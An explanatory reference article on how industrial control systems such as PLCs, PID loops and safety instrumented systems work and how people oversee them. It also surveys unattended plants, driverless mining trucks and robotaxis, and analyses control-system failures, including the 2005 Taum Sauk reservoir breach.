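# Industrial systems that run with little human supervision: how they fail and how they are overseen

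## How does a plant run itself by fixed rules?

Industrial control systems are the instruments, computers, valves, switches and motors that keep a physical process within limits set by people. Refineries, power stations, waterworks, car factories and pipelines depend on them. Most are rule-based systems, in which engineers wrote every response in advance as logic, a formula or a sequence of steps, and the equipment carries out those responses second by second without human approval. A smaller number include behaviour that a computer derived from data.

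A water tank shows how a rule-based system works. A pipe with a motorised valve fills the tank, and the rest of the plant draws water from the bottom at whatever rate it needs. The level has to stay at 60 per cent of the tank's height.

### Holding the level

A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares it with the setpoint, the target value of 60, and works out a command for the actuator, the part that moves something. Here the actuator is the motor on the inflow valve. The water rises or falls, the sensor measures again, and the cycle repeats. This is a control loop, and a large plant contains many of them. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a cycle can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

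Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each command feeds back into the next. In an open loop, the valve would stay at a fixed opening, say 40 per cent, and the level would hold only as long as the plant drew exactly as much water as the valve let in. In manual mode, a person works the valve.

What rule should turn a reading into a valve position? The usual answer is a formula with three terms, proportional, integral and derivative, which give it the name PID:

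u = Kp·e + Ki∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here u is the command, in percentage points of valve opening above or below a normal position. The error e is the setpoint minus the measured level, and t is time. The gains Kp, Ki and Kd are fixed numbers that set how strongly each term affects the command. An engineer chooses them when commissioning the loop.

Suppose the controller takes one step using only the proportional term. The level has dropped to 55, so e is 60 − 55 = 5. With Kp at 2, the term is 2 × 5 = 10, and the valve opens by 10 percentage points, from 40 per cent to 50.

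That term can leave the level permanently below its target. Suppose the plant starts drawing more water for good, and the valve must stay 10 points further open to keep the level steady. With Kp at 2, those 10 points require an error of 5, so the level settles at 55 instead of returning to 60.

The integral term corrects this by adding up the error over time. If the level stays 5 points low for four minutes, the total is 20, and with Ki at 0.5 per minute the term adds 10 points of valve opening. The term keeps changing while any error remains, so a well-tuned loop settles only at the setpoint. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, de/dt. If the level is rising toward the setpoint by 2 points a minute, de/dt is −2, and a Kd of 1 minute takes 2 points off the valve opening before the level arrives, which limits the overshoot. The level swings up and down if the gains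 are too high and responds slowly if they are too low.

### The program in the controller

The computer that evaluates this formula is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged machine built for factory floors. Most PLCs in service follow an international programming standard, IEC 61131-3, and its scan cycle (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*). (Under a newer standard, IEC 61499, the program responds to events as they occur.) In each scan, the PLC reads all its inputs and stores a copy, runs the whole program on that copy, and then writes all the results to the outputs together before starting again. The integral in the PID formula becomes a running sum from scan to scan, and the derivative becomes the difference between the last two errors, divided by the time between them.

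The scheme is crude, but its timing is easy to work out. Suppose a scan takes 10 milliseconds. If a float switch closes just after the PLC has read its inputs, the PLC does not detect the change until the next scan. The pump that the switch controls stops at the end of that scan, nearly 20 milliseconds after the switch closed. The delay will be longer only if a scan takes longer. Many processes need this regularity, and NIST gives it as a reason for automating, since people may be unable to keep to such timing reliably.

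Much of a PLC's program is plain logic. Engineers often write it in ladder logic, a graphical language that imitates the wiring diagrams of relays, the electrically operated switches that did this work before computers. Each rung joins a condition to a result. For example, the outlet pump runs if someone has pressed the start button and the level is above 10 per cent.

Rungs like these combine into sequences. If the tank were a mixing vessel, the program might fill it to 60 per cent, close the inflow, run the stirrer for ten minutes and open the drain. Each step would begin only when a stated condition for the end of the previous step was met.

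An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks or forces an action regardless of what the rest of the program is doing. One interlock on the tank prevents the outlet pump from starting when the level is under 10 per cent, because the pump would run dry. Another forces the inflow valve shut at 90 per cent. Usage varies, and a table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) applies the term to the safety instrumented functions described below. An alarm alerts people but doesn't move any equipment. At 80 per cent, a light flashes and a horn sounds, and someone has to be there to respond.

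Once engineers have tuned the timers, counters and PID loops on site, the PLC runs what Liu and colleagues call "a largely fixed automation task". If the task changes, someone has to reprogram the PLC or buy different hardware.

### From one loop to a whole plant

A refinery or a power station ties its loops together with a distributed control system (DCS), the network of controllers and operator screens that runs a large continuous plant. Supervisory computers send setpoints to the local controllers and collect readings from them. Loops can also be nested. For example, the tank's level loop could adjust the inflow setpoint, in litres per minute, of a second, faster loop that measures the flow and moves the valve. A person who changes one number at the top may therefore set off a chain of adjustments that no one orders individually. NIST notes that dividing the plant into modules in this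 way also reduces the damage a single fault does to the whole.

Pipelines, water networks and power grids cover too large an area for this arrangement. Their operators use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), in which a control centre polls distant sites at intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds, and a PLC or similar unit at each site runs the local process between polls. The smallest systems are machines controlled by a PLC alone, generally with no central server or operator screen. NIST says they mainly provide closed-loop control "with minimal human involvement".

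### A second system that only shuts things down

All the rules on the tank so far rely on one level sensor. If it sticks at 55, the controller calculates an error of 5 on every scan, the integral term grows, and the valve keeps opening until the tank overflows. The interlock at 90 per cent and the alarm at 80 will not trigger if they use the same sensor. If the tank holds petrol or acid instead of water, the overflow could kill people.

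Hazardous plants therefore have a safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate set of sensors, logic and valves or switches used only to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit. On the tank, it might consist of a second level switch at 95 per cent, its own small computer or relay circuit, and its own shut-off valve in the inflow pipe. The automatic closing of that valve is called a trip. Each automatic response of this kind is called a safety instrumented function, and one SIS may perform many.

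IEC 61511-1 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's international standard for these systems in the process industries. Its first edition (IEC, 2003), since replaced by a 2016 edition, requires an ordinary control system to be separate enough that it cannot compromise the SIS. The two may share a sensor or valve whose failure would both upset the process and require a trip, but only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. After a trip, the SIS normally holds the safe state until it is reset. There is normally also an emergency stop, or some other manual means, that works even if the logic has failed. Older plants kept the SIS physically apart from every other network. Some newer designs connect it to other networks so that operators can see what it is doing, which makes it less isolated.

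Until the 1980s, the logic in safety systems consisted of relays, according to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. When PLCs arrived, many specialists doubted that they belonged in these systems. Relay circuits were familiar and comparatively easy to check, whereas a fault in a program could stay hidden for years until an unusual operating condition triggered it. Programs were also easier to alter, so each update might introduce a new fault, and there was no agreed method for developing safety-critical software. Specialists came to accept PLCs partly because digital systems could diagnose their own faults and handle far more logic than anyone could wire by hand, and partly because of a common standard, IEC 61508, which first appeared in 1998 and on which IEC 61511 builds.

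Both standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), a band from 1 to 4 that sets how rarely a function may fail dangerously. The levels use two scales because safety functions work in two ways. Some, like the tank's overfill trip, act only on demand. The trip sits idle until the level passes 95 per cent, and an undetected failure has no effect until the level controller fails too. Such functions are measured by the probability that they will not act when needed. Others keep a process safe from minute to minute, so a dangerous failure creates the hazard without a second fault. Lundteigen gives many machines and railway signalling as examples. These functions are measured by dangerous failures per hour. The hourly scale usually applies when demands come more than once a year.

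| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A SIL 2 overfill trip is allowed to fail to close its valve between one time in a thousand and one time in a hundred when it is needed. Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes such equipment, puts the limit at one dangerous failure per 100 demands. SIL 4 is rare in the process industries, and IEC tells designers to avoid needing it where they reasonably can, because that level of performance is hard to reach and maintain.

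The table also shows that the ordinary control system gets little credit in a safety case. Unless its builders follow the safety standard, IEC does not allow anyone to assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in eleven years. This rate is the upper limit of the SIL 1 range. A level controller may therefore count for almost nothing in the safety case even after running for a decade without trouble.

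The bands are less exact than they look. Engineers can estimate statistically how often valves will wear out or circuits burn out, because components of one type tend to fail at a predictable rate. A wrong limit in the specification or a mistake in the program has no such rate, and the IEC acknowledges that engineers can judge many causes of this kind only qualitatively.

### How closely people watch

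People can supervise a system like this to three degrees. Under the closest supervision, a person approves each action. For example, software may propose lowering the tank's setpoint to 50 overnight, but nothing changes until an operator accepts. Under looser supervision, the loop moves the valve by itself while an operator watches the level on a screen, ready to switch to manual. Under the loosest, nobody watches continuously, and a person learns of trouble from a phone alarm, the next inspection or a report from neighbours.

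The speed of a process limits how closely people can supervise it. A PLC with a 10-millisecond scan recalculates its outputs a hundred times a second, and no operator could approve each result. Approval makes sense for slow, infrequent decisions such as setpoints, start-ups and program changes. One tank can therefore fall under all three degrees of supervision at once, with an operator approving the setpoint and occasionally checking the level while nobody follows the individual scans. Unattended operation is different because it means only that nobody is at the machine, and someone may still be watching every reading from a distant control room.

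Human supervision can also be a formal part of the safety instrumented system (SIS). If a fault in the SIS leaves the plant dependent on an operator to close a valve when an alarm sounds, the IEC standard treats that alarm as part of the SIS. When a human action is part of the SIS, the designers must include the operator's availability and reliability when they calculate the system's performance.

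In its handbook, NIST states that human oversight is essential in most safety-critical operations, but it also describes programmable logic controller (PLC) set-ups that run with hardly any. Both can be true only if "oversight" includes much more than watching, such as choosing the limits, testing the automatic shutdowns and reading the logs afterwards.

### Whether fixed rules count as AI

A learned controller takes in the same measurements as the tank's PLC and sends the same kind of command, but no engineer wrote the rule that connects the measurements to the command. A computer fitted that rule to data or found it by trial and error, usually in a simulator, as a later section describes.

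Either kind of controller can run under any of the three degrees of supervision, so the absence of people does not show which kind a plant uses. A plant can also use machine learning without letting it move the valves. Liu and colleagues find that AI in industrial control is still mostly added to a traditional core, for instance as a camera system that inspects products or an assistant that helps engineers write programs.

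Few people would object to calling a learned controller artificial intelligence, but two sets of public authorities have reached different conclusions about whether the tank's PLC counts.

In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in industrial plants with partner agencies from North America, Europe and New Zealand. They define AI as a system that uses inputs from machines and people to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A rung of ladder logic that shuts a valve fits this definition, so the agencies classify ladder logic, along with a class of safety instrumented systems, as AI that does not use machine learning.

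They make little use of it. Their advice concentrates on machine learning, language models and software agents because, they say, these raise more complex safety and security questions. They add only that the advice may also suit older, logic-based automation. The fuller definition in their appendix, taken from US law, also fits a PLC poorly. It describes AI systems as abstracting what they perceive into models and using those models to form options, and the rung that closes a valve at 90 per cent does neither.

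The European Union's AI Act draws a different boundary, based on whether a system "infers" from its input how to generate an output. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, leaves out systems that rest on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". That wording appears to exclude the tank's level loop, interlocks and overfill trip.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) support this reading, although they never mention PLCs. They repeat the recital and exclude any system that works by fixed, human-programmed rules and involves no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of its life. Their examples are databases, spreadsheets and survey software. Autonomy is necessary but not sufficient for a system to count as AI, so a pumping station is not AI merely because it runs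 without staff. The definition does cover learned controllers, and the guidelines give the example of a robot arm that learns to grasp objects by trial and error.

The line between AI and other software is less clear for some systems. Expert systems count as AI, even though human specialists wrote the rules that they apply to new cases by logical inference. Yet the guidelines also refer in passing to "non-AI medical device expert systems", and they exclude a chess program that searches ahead with a hand-written scoring rule, although they earlier list search methods among AI techniques. Some machine learning is also excluded, for example where it only speeds up a well-established optimisation method. An industrial controller that fits a simple model to plant data and uses it to calculate the next valve movement could plausibly be classified either way.

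Programs written by AI also complicate the recital's exemption, which covers rules defined "solely" by people. In a small demonstration, Liu and colleagues had a language-model agent write and install the control program for a mock sorting line, in which coloured lights stood in for the conveyor, the sensor and the robot arm. The finished program ran as ordinary fixed logic, but no person had written it.

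The Commission issued a draft of the guidelines on 6 February 2025. The next day, *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), criticised the draft as unclear. The July 2025 version is not binding either. The European Commission rules out any exhaustive list, asks for a judgement based on each system's architecture and functions, and leaves the authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. It also expects the vast majority of systems that qualify as AI to face no requirements under the Act, so being classified as AI will make little difference to many plants.

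This reference covers both rule-based systems and learned controllers, because an overflowing tank does the same damage whichever type controls the valve. It uses those names rather than "AI".

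## Where do machines run industry today with few people watching?

The oldest unattended plants are small. A pumping station, an electrical substation or a small hydropower plant can go for days without a visitor. A PLC runs each site by fixed rules, and staff in one SCADA control room may oversee dozens of sites. They change setpoints, start and stop units, and answer alarms. Crews drive out to clear screens, replace sensors and make repairs. Nobody seems to have counted these stations worldwide.

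How long a person has to step in depends on the fault. A slowly draining reservoir may give operators hours to respond. A short circuit on a power line leaves only a fraction of a second, so a protective relay opens the breaker automatically. If the control room polls the site once a minute, its operators find out afterwards.

### An offshore platform run from land

Aker BP, a Norwegian oil company, is applying the same arrangement to a far more hazardous plant. Staff in an onshore control room in Stavanger will operate the three platforms of its Yggdrasil development, more than 150 kilometres off the Norwegian coast. Two of the platforms, Hugin B and Munin, will normally have nobody on board, and Aker BP hopes to leave the third, Hugin A, unstaffed for periods.

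Yggdrasil has not produced any oil yet, so everything about how its platforms will run is still a plan. Aker BP connected it to the Norwegian power grid in mid-2026 (Offshore, *Aker BP switches on power from shore for North Sea Yggdrasil project*, 2026), and the deck section of Hugin B left the yard on 6 July (PortNews, *Aker BP sends Hugin B topside to Yggdrasil*, 2026). In late October, Aker BP still expected first production in summer 2027 (Offshore Engineer, *Aker BP's Profit Climbs 50%, Major Projects on Track for 2027 Start-Up*, 2026).

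The fullest account of that plan comes from Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, which supplies the control systems. He writes in POWER that an algorithm whose answer varies slightly between runs is a risk in a process plant. Fixed logic will move the equipment. AI will flag anomalies, rank jobs and draft shift plans, and human operators will still make the final decisions.

The long-term aim is to start the field with one button. Start-up now means bringing pumps, compressors and other drives back in an exact order while well pressure changes from day to day. Koch says one misstep can mean a week of lost production or a helicopter trip for technicians. The button would presumably trigger a much longer version of the tank's fill, stir and drain sequence, and technicians would still have to fly out when a pump failed. A few companies, including ENEOS in Japan, Aramco in Saudi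 Arabia and some operators of data-centre cooling, let learned controllers adjust a live process, which a later section covers.

### Factories with the lights off

A "dark" or "lights-out" factory keeps producing with nobody on the floor. The usual example is Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker whose robots build other robots at its plant near Mount Fuji. Since the early 2000s, magazines have repeated the company's claim that the plant can run unsupervised for up to 30 days.

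Xiaomi says the phone plant it opened in Beijing's Changping district in 2024 runs around the clock and can produce 10 million phones a year. That averages about one phone every three seconds, not one every second as some press reports said. Xiaomi also says its software finds and corrects production faults, but there seems to be no public outside audit of that software or of how many people work at the plant.

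*探访“黑灯工厂”* (Wu and Hong, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes a workshop at Shenyang Machine Tool, in north-east China, with almost nobody in it at ten in the evening. Driverless carts bring workpieces to more than ten large machining centres, where robot arms clamp them in place. The company has converted three workshops in this way. A section head told the reporters that one worker used to tend one or two machines and load them by hand, and that productivity has since risen by 50 per cent.

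Machine tools of this kind normally cut metal by a fixed program, but the AI that Wu and Hong describe recognises open flames and people smoking in key areas and raises an alarm. The need for a smoking alarm suggests that people are presumably in the factory for part of the day. Wu and Hong also call an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel a dark factory. Robots there inspect and clean around two large grinding mills, while staff control the whole process from a room two kilometres away.

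Singh (2026) writes in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* that a machining cell that makes one part for weeks can run overnight without staff, using robot loaders, automatic gauges and tool-wear sensors. The same cell can fail if the product changes or a single fixture drifts out of tolerance. Workshops with short production runs also rarely earn back the cost of the extra sensors and inspection equipment.

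Maintenance is another limit, because breakdowns in an unattended plant have to be predicted. In principle, a digital twin, a computer model that runs on live data from the equipment, could predict that a tool is wearing out and order a replacement. Singh finds that many installations only display the data and send nothing back to the machine, so someone still has to be there to read the display.

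No independent count of dark factories seems to exist. Wu and Hong report official Chinese totals of more than 56,000 basic "smart factories", 9,000 advanced ones and 500 in a higher grade, but a smart factory can have a full workforce.

### Trains and container ports

A train is easier to automate than a car because it cannot steer and signalling rules already determine which train may enter a stretch of track. The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless iron-ore trains in the Pilbara region of Western Australia since 2018. The signalling system assigns each train a length of track, and an on-board computer controls the train's speed within it, while staff in Perth monitor the network. A loaded ore train is more than two kilometres long and stops so slowly that a controller who sees a vehicle stuck on a crossing may be unable to prevent a collision.

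Many metro lines also run without a driver. UITP, the association of public transport operators, counted about 1,000 kilometres of fully automated metro in 2018. These lines still have control-room staff and workers who can reach a stalled train, free a jammed door or lead passengers out through the tunnel.

In an automated container port, software assigns each container a place in the yard and a vehicle to fetch it. Driverless carriers follow mapped lanes inside a fenced yard, and cranes stack the containers, mostly by fixed rules and scheduling formulas. People do the less regular work. A remote operator often guides the last few metres when a crane lowers a container onto a lorry, and dockworkers still fasten and release containers on the ship by hand. Counts of automated ports vary because definitions differ on how much of this work must be automated.

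### How a driverless mine truck finds its way

Open-pit mines probably have more driverless heavy vehicles than any other industry. Nordqvist (2026) gives practical reasons for this in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines*. The mining company owns the roads, writes the traffic rules, decides who may enter and trains everyone who does, and the trucks repeat the same few routes.

Mining Digital's *CiDi Eyes Overseas Expansion for Autonomous Mining* lists the parts of one such system, sold by the Chinese company CiDi: the trucks, a module that coordinates them, a central dispatch system and a station from which people operate excavators remotely. A trip begins when the dispatch software sends an empty truck to an excavator, ideally one without a queue. The truck receives a route along mapped roads and finds its position by satellite. A control loop like the one on the water tank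 steers the truck, except that the error is the truck's distance from the planned line. Traffic software keeps two trucks from entering the same junction at once. At the excavator, the truck and the excavator's operator exchange signals about where the truck should stop and when loading is complete.

CiDi's chief executive, Albert Hu, says in *Autonomous mining's next challenge* (Cooper, 2026) that the hard part is making decisions for the whole fleet at once. If a truck breaks down on a narrow road, the software has to work out which trucks should wait and which should pass. Battery trucks make this harder because hundreds of them may need the same few chargers.

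Satellite positioning is a weak point. At the Hainan Leiming mine in southern China, disturbances in the upper atmosphere degrade the signal for several hours a day. EACON, another Chinese supplier, says in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) that its trucks work there anyway, but does not explain how.

The trucks detect obstacles with cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, according to the trade journal Skillings. When something appears in the path, the truck has to slow or stop by itself. For example, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, or about 11 metres a second, needs about 31 metres to stop if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If its sensors first detect a parked car from 60 metres away, it has the other 29 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, to recognise the car and start braking.

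Rio Tinto monitors its driverless Pilbara trucks from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. A person there could hardly notice a car near a truck, judge the danger and send a command in time. Remote staff can do more once the truck has stopped, for instance by rerouting it or calling someone on site to clear the road.

Fixed rules can dispatch trucks and drive them along a set path. Nordqvist describes Rio Tinto's trucks as following predefined routes. Recognising a person or a rock in a camera image usually requires a model trained on data, so most driverless mining trucks combine fixed rules with trained models. EACON plans to use training for the driving as well, with "end-to-end" algorithms in which one trained system turns sensor readings into driving commands.

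### How many trucks there are

Most published fleet figures come from the companies that sell the equipment. The main outside count is in *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), by the market research firm GlobalData.

| Who gives the figure | Trucks | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komatsu | 1,000 | April 2026 | Very large trucks commissioned since 2008 |
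| EACON | over 3,100 | June 2026 | Its own active trucks, at 38 sites |
| CiDi | over 1,900 | June 2026 | Trucks shipped to date |
| EACON | about 6,000 | June 2026 | All suppliers' active trucks in China |
| GlobalData | 3,843 | July 2026 | Trucks in China, including "autonomous-ready" |
| GlobalData | 5,684 | July 2026 | Trucks worldwide, including "autonomous-ready" |

EACON's estimate for China alone is higher than GlobalData's total for the world, even though GlobalData includes trucks that have the equipment but may still have drivers. EACON's and CiDi's own fleets add up to about 5,000 trucks, also well above GlobalData's figure for China. However, some of CiDi's trucks are abroad, and some that it has shipped may not be working. GlobalData may also have missed mines. It is unclear which total is closer, and EACON has a commercial interest in its own estimate, which gives it more than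 half the market.

The companies' figures are also sometimes inconsistent. EACON's press release of 13 July, *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026), still gave over 2,500 trucks and 30 projects, perhaps because nobody had updated its standard closing paragraph. Yicai Global's *UK's MMD Allies With CiDi to Bring Chinese Firm's Autonomous Haulage System* reports that CiDi delivered more than 1,500 trucks in the first half of 2025 alone, which would leave only about 400 for the rest of the company's history up to June 2026.

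The growth is less doubtful. GlobalData's count for China rose from 562 in 2024 to 2,090 in July 2025, according to Mining Technology, and then rose another 84 per cent in a year. Government policy is one reason. Hu told Cooper that the Chinese authorities set regional and yearly targets for the share of equipment that is driverless.

Komatsu's 1,000th autonomous truck, which can carry 290 tonnes, went to a gold mine in Nevada, according to Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026). The Japanese company says its customers have moved 11.5 billion tonnes with its autonomous system. Canadian Mining Journal repeats the company's claim to be the global leader, but GlobalData ranks two Chinese manufacturers, Tonly and LGMG, ahead of it by number of autonomous trucks. At Roy Hill, an Australian iron-ore mine, 78 trucks converted to run autonomously have moved more than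 500 million tonnes, according to figures from the owner and its supplier Epiroc in The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

Driverless equipment is still uncommon in mining as a whole. In *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*, Robarts (2025) uses GlobalData's reports to put autonomous, autonomous-ready and remotely operated machines at 4.2 per cent of the main types of mining equipment, with ten mines holding 30 per cent of these machines. The share is higher among haul trucks. About a tenth of China's are driverless, according to Mining Weekly's *China's CiDi eyes overseas sales of autonomous mining machines this year* (2026), and the share at Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines is about 90 per cent.

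### On public roads

Robotaxis rely much more on learned behaviour, because no one can write a rule for everything that happens in a street. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) says that Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. The news site Semafor reported the plan, citing unnamed people. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) notes that Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes.

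The number of trips is easier to check than the number of cars. Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to data from the state's utilities regulator reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

Driverless lorries are at an earlier stage. The American company Aurora began carrying freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the lorry maker's request. No independent count of driverless lorries seems to exist.

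### The people who remain

Industrial systems described as having "no driver" often do run without one, but they almost always still involve people. Operators rarely publish a full headcount, so the best available evidence is the jobs they mention in their announcements.

CiDi does give a ratio of one person monitoring about 100 trucks. Someone who did nothing else could give each truck 36 seconds of attention an hour. A later section covers how well a person can supervise that many machines. At that ratio, CiDi's largest fleet, of 220 trucks, would need three monitors per shift, plus people for other jobs. CiDi's customers most often choose a product that combines driverless trucks with remotely operated excavators, so each working excavator still needs its own operator or a share of one operator's time.

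Yicai Global reports that CiDi's 56 driverless trucks at one coal mine in north-west China worked without safety staff on site. The trucks shared the roads with about 500 vehicles that had drivers, roughly nine in ten of the vehicles at the mine.

Even a small driverless fleet needs people to support it. Engineers spent a long period fitting six trucks with electronic controls and testing them elsewhere before EACON began running them without safety drivers at a gold mine in Western Australia in July 2026. At first the trucks ran only by day, while EACON trained the site team for night work. Krishnan reports in Skillings that they were also working nights by August. The company says it is building up a local team for operations, technical support and training.

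Newer designs also make it harder for people to step in. EACON (2026) announced in August that its system now runs on a truck with no cab. If the software fails on a haul road, a mechanic cannot climb in and drive the truck away, so the mine needs another way to move 136 tonnes of payload. Robotaxi companies have a similar need, and Stumpf notes that Waymo will need more remote helpers as its fleet grows.

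The table shows where the remaining people are and roughly how long they have to act. The times are estimates based on the speed of each process, because operators do not publish them.

| Sector | Type of control | Where the people are | Time to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and water stations | Fixed rules on site | Shared control room, travelling crews | Hours for a slow change in level, none for a short circuit |
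| Yggdrasil platforms (planned) | Fixed logic, with AI as adviser | Control room on land, technicians by helicopter | Minutes for a slow upset, none for a fast one |
| Dark factories | Mostly fixed programs, some learned image recognition | Control room, day staff, maintenance crews | Minutes to hours if the machine stops safely, almost none if a tool breaks |
| Driverless trains | Fixed signalling and speed rules | Remote control room, track and station crews | Seconds to minutes, sometimes less than the train needs to stop |
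| Automated ports | Fixed rules and scheduling software | Remote crane operators, dockworkers on the ship | Seconds during a lift |
| Mine trucks | Rules for routes, often learned recognition of obstacles | Remote monitors, excavator operators, site crews | Two or three seconds for an obstacle, minutes once stopped |
| Robotaxis | Largely learned | Remote helpers, roadside crews | A second or two in traffic, minutes once stopped |

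## How do rule-based systems fail?

When a rule-based system causes an accident, its program has often run exactly as written. It may have acted on a false reading or encountered a situation that its programmers never considered. Parts also break, but a broken sensor does much of its damage because the program keeps using its readings.

### Thirty-four incidents

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), examined 34 incidents to find the origins of such faults. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) uses case studies to show how ordinary precautions could have prevented the incidents. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the study summarises 22 of them by primary and secondary cause, leaving 12 for fuller treatment. HSE then counted how many primary causes arose at each stage of a system's life. The last column below is calculated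 from HSE's percentages.

| Stage that produced the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

A system's specification, which sets out what it has to do and under which conditions, can be wrong even when every part works. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a site that drew its firefighting water from a supply that normally had enough pressure. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and people switched to another source. When someone shut off the supply by mistake, pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent, although no more water could arrive. The alarm worked as specified, but its designers should have specified that it detect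 a loss of water supply rather than low pressure.

HSE concluded that about three-fifths of the failures were in place before the system started work. Specification and design account for 20 of the 34 incidents, or 59 per cent, and counting the two installation faults as well would raise the share to 65 per cent. The largest group of faults was in the specification itself, so checking a program against its specification would not catch them.

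These figures are old and rest on few cases. HSE published the analysis in 1995 and left it unchanged in 2003, saying the findings still applied. Moving two incidents from one row to another would change both rows' shares by six percentage points. HSE also studied only systems that had failed, so its figures don't measure how often control systems fail. A later French government study, ARIA (2015), draws on industrial accidents up to the end of 2012 and also lists programming and system design among the root causes, along with maintenance, organisation and the layout of controls.

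A single primary cause per incident also hides how faults combine. The official investigations of individual accidents show this better.

### Taum Sauk: pumps that obeyed a false reading

The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri stores energy by pumping water to a mountaintop reservoir and generates electricity by letting it run back down. In 2005, operators at another power station started and stopped the pumps remotely, on instructions from a control centre in St Louis. Nobody was on site at night to watch the reservoir fill, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*. The reservoir had no spillway, so the only protection against overfilling was to stop the pumps in time.

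The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses such dams, appointed three independent engineers to find out why this protection failed. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, explain that the plant measured its water level with pressure sensors deep in the reservoir. The controller converted the pressure into a depth of water and added the height at which the sensors were supposed to be. If the sensors rose by 4 feet, they had 4 feet less water above them, so the calculated level was 4 feet too low.

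In 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir with a membrane to stop leaks. To avoid drilling through the membrane, it did not anchor the sensors' protective piping in the concrete. The fasteners that held the piping to steel cables later failed, and the piping bowed sideways, lifting the sensors inside it.

AmerenUE had warnings. On 25 September 2005, wind from the remains of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the reservoir wall. FERC's staff report, *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), describes the company's response. Two days after the waves, employees estimated that the readings were 0.4 feet too low and had the program add the difference. They also removed one of the three sensors from the average. In early October they discovered the bowed piping and lowered the pumps' shutoff levels by about 2 feet. An internal message explained that this was "so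 that we won't pump over the reservoir walls". The company had a stiffer mounting designed but put off installing it until the spring. In the meantime, staff checked the readings against a visible gauge once a week.

The 2-foot margin was too small. At 4.39 on the morning of 14 December, the controller stopped the first pump at an indicated level of 1,591.6 feet above sea level. At 5.15 the remote operator stopped the second by hand, as St Louis had instructed, just before the automatic stop was due. The screen showed 1,593.7 feet. The investigators estimated from the overflow marks and another gauge that the water had reached about 1,597.7 feet.

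| Height, in feet above sea level | What was there |
|---|---|
| 1,593.7 | Indicated level when the last pump stopped |
| 1,594.0 | Automatic stop for the second pump |
| 1,597.0 | Lowest section of the reservoir wall |
| 1,597.4 | Lower backup probe |
| 1,597.7 | Upper backup probe, and the estimated real water level |
| 1,598.0 | Top of the wall beside the probes |

The backup consisted of two metal probes near the top of the reservoir, each of which completed an electrical circuit when water touched it. When AmerenUE installed the probes in November 2004, they hung at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet, and contact with either would stop the pumps and sound an alarm. After some false shutdowns, which staff attributed to waves, the company changed the program so that both probes had to stay wet for 60 seconds. Someone also moved the probes up to the heights in the table. Those heights may have looked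 safe because the probes hung at a higher section of the wall. The rock under the wall had settled unevenly, and the lowest section was a foot lower than the section at the probes.

On 14 December the water probably reached the lower probe, but it did not keep both probes wet for a minute, so under the revised rule the program did nothing. Both probes worked when investigators tested them afterwards. FERC's staff calculated that the original either-probe rule, even with a 10-second delay, would have kept the last 3.6 inches of water out of the reservoir. By then the water would already have been 5 inches above the lowest section of the wall. The revised rule made the overflow worse, but the probes were set so high that some water would have overflowed under either rule.

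The backup had another fault. In the program for one of the two pumps, the name of the probes' signal was missing two letters, so the program could never have received it. This did no harm on the day of the breach, because that pump had already stopped. AmerenUE found the mistake only during its investigation afterwards.

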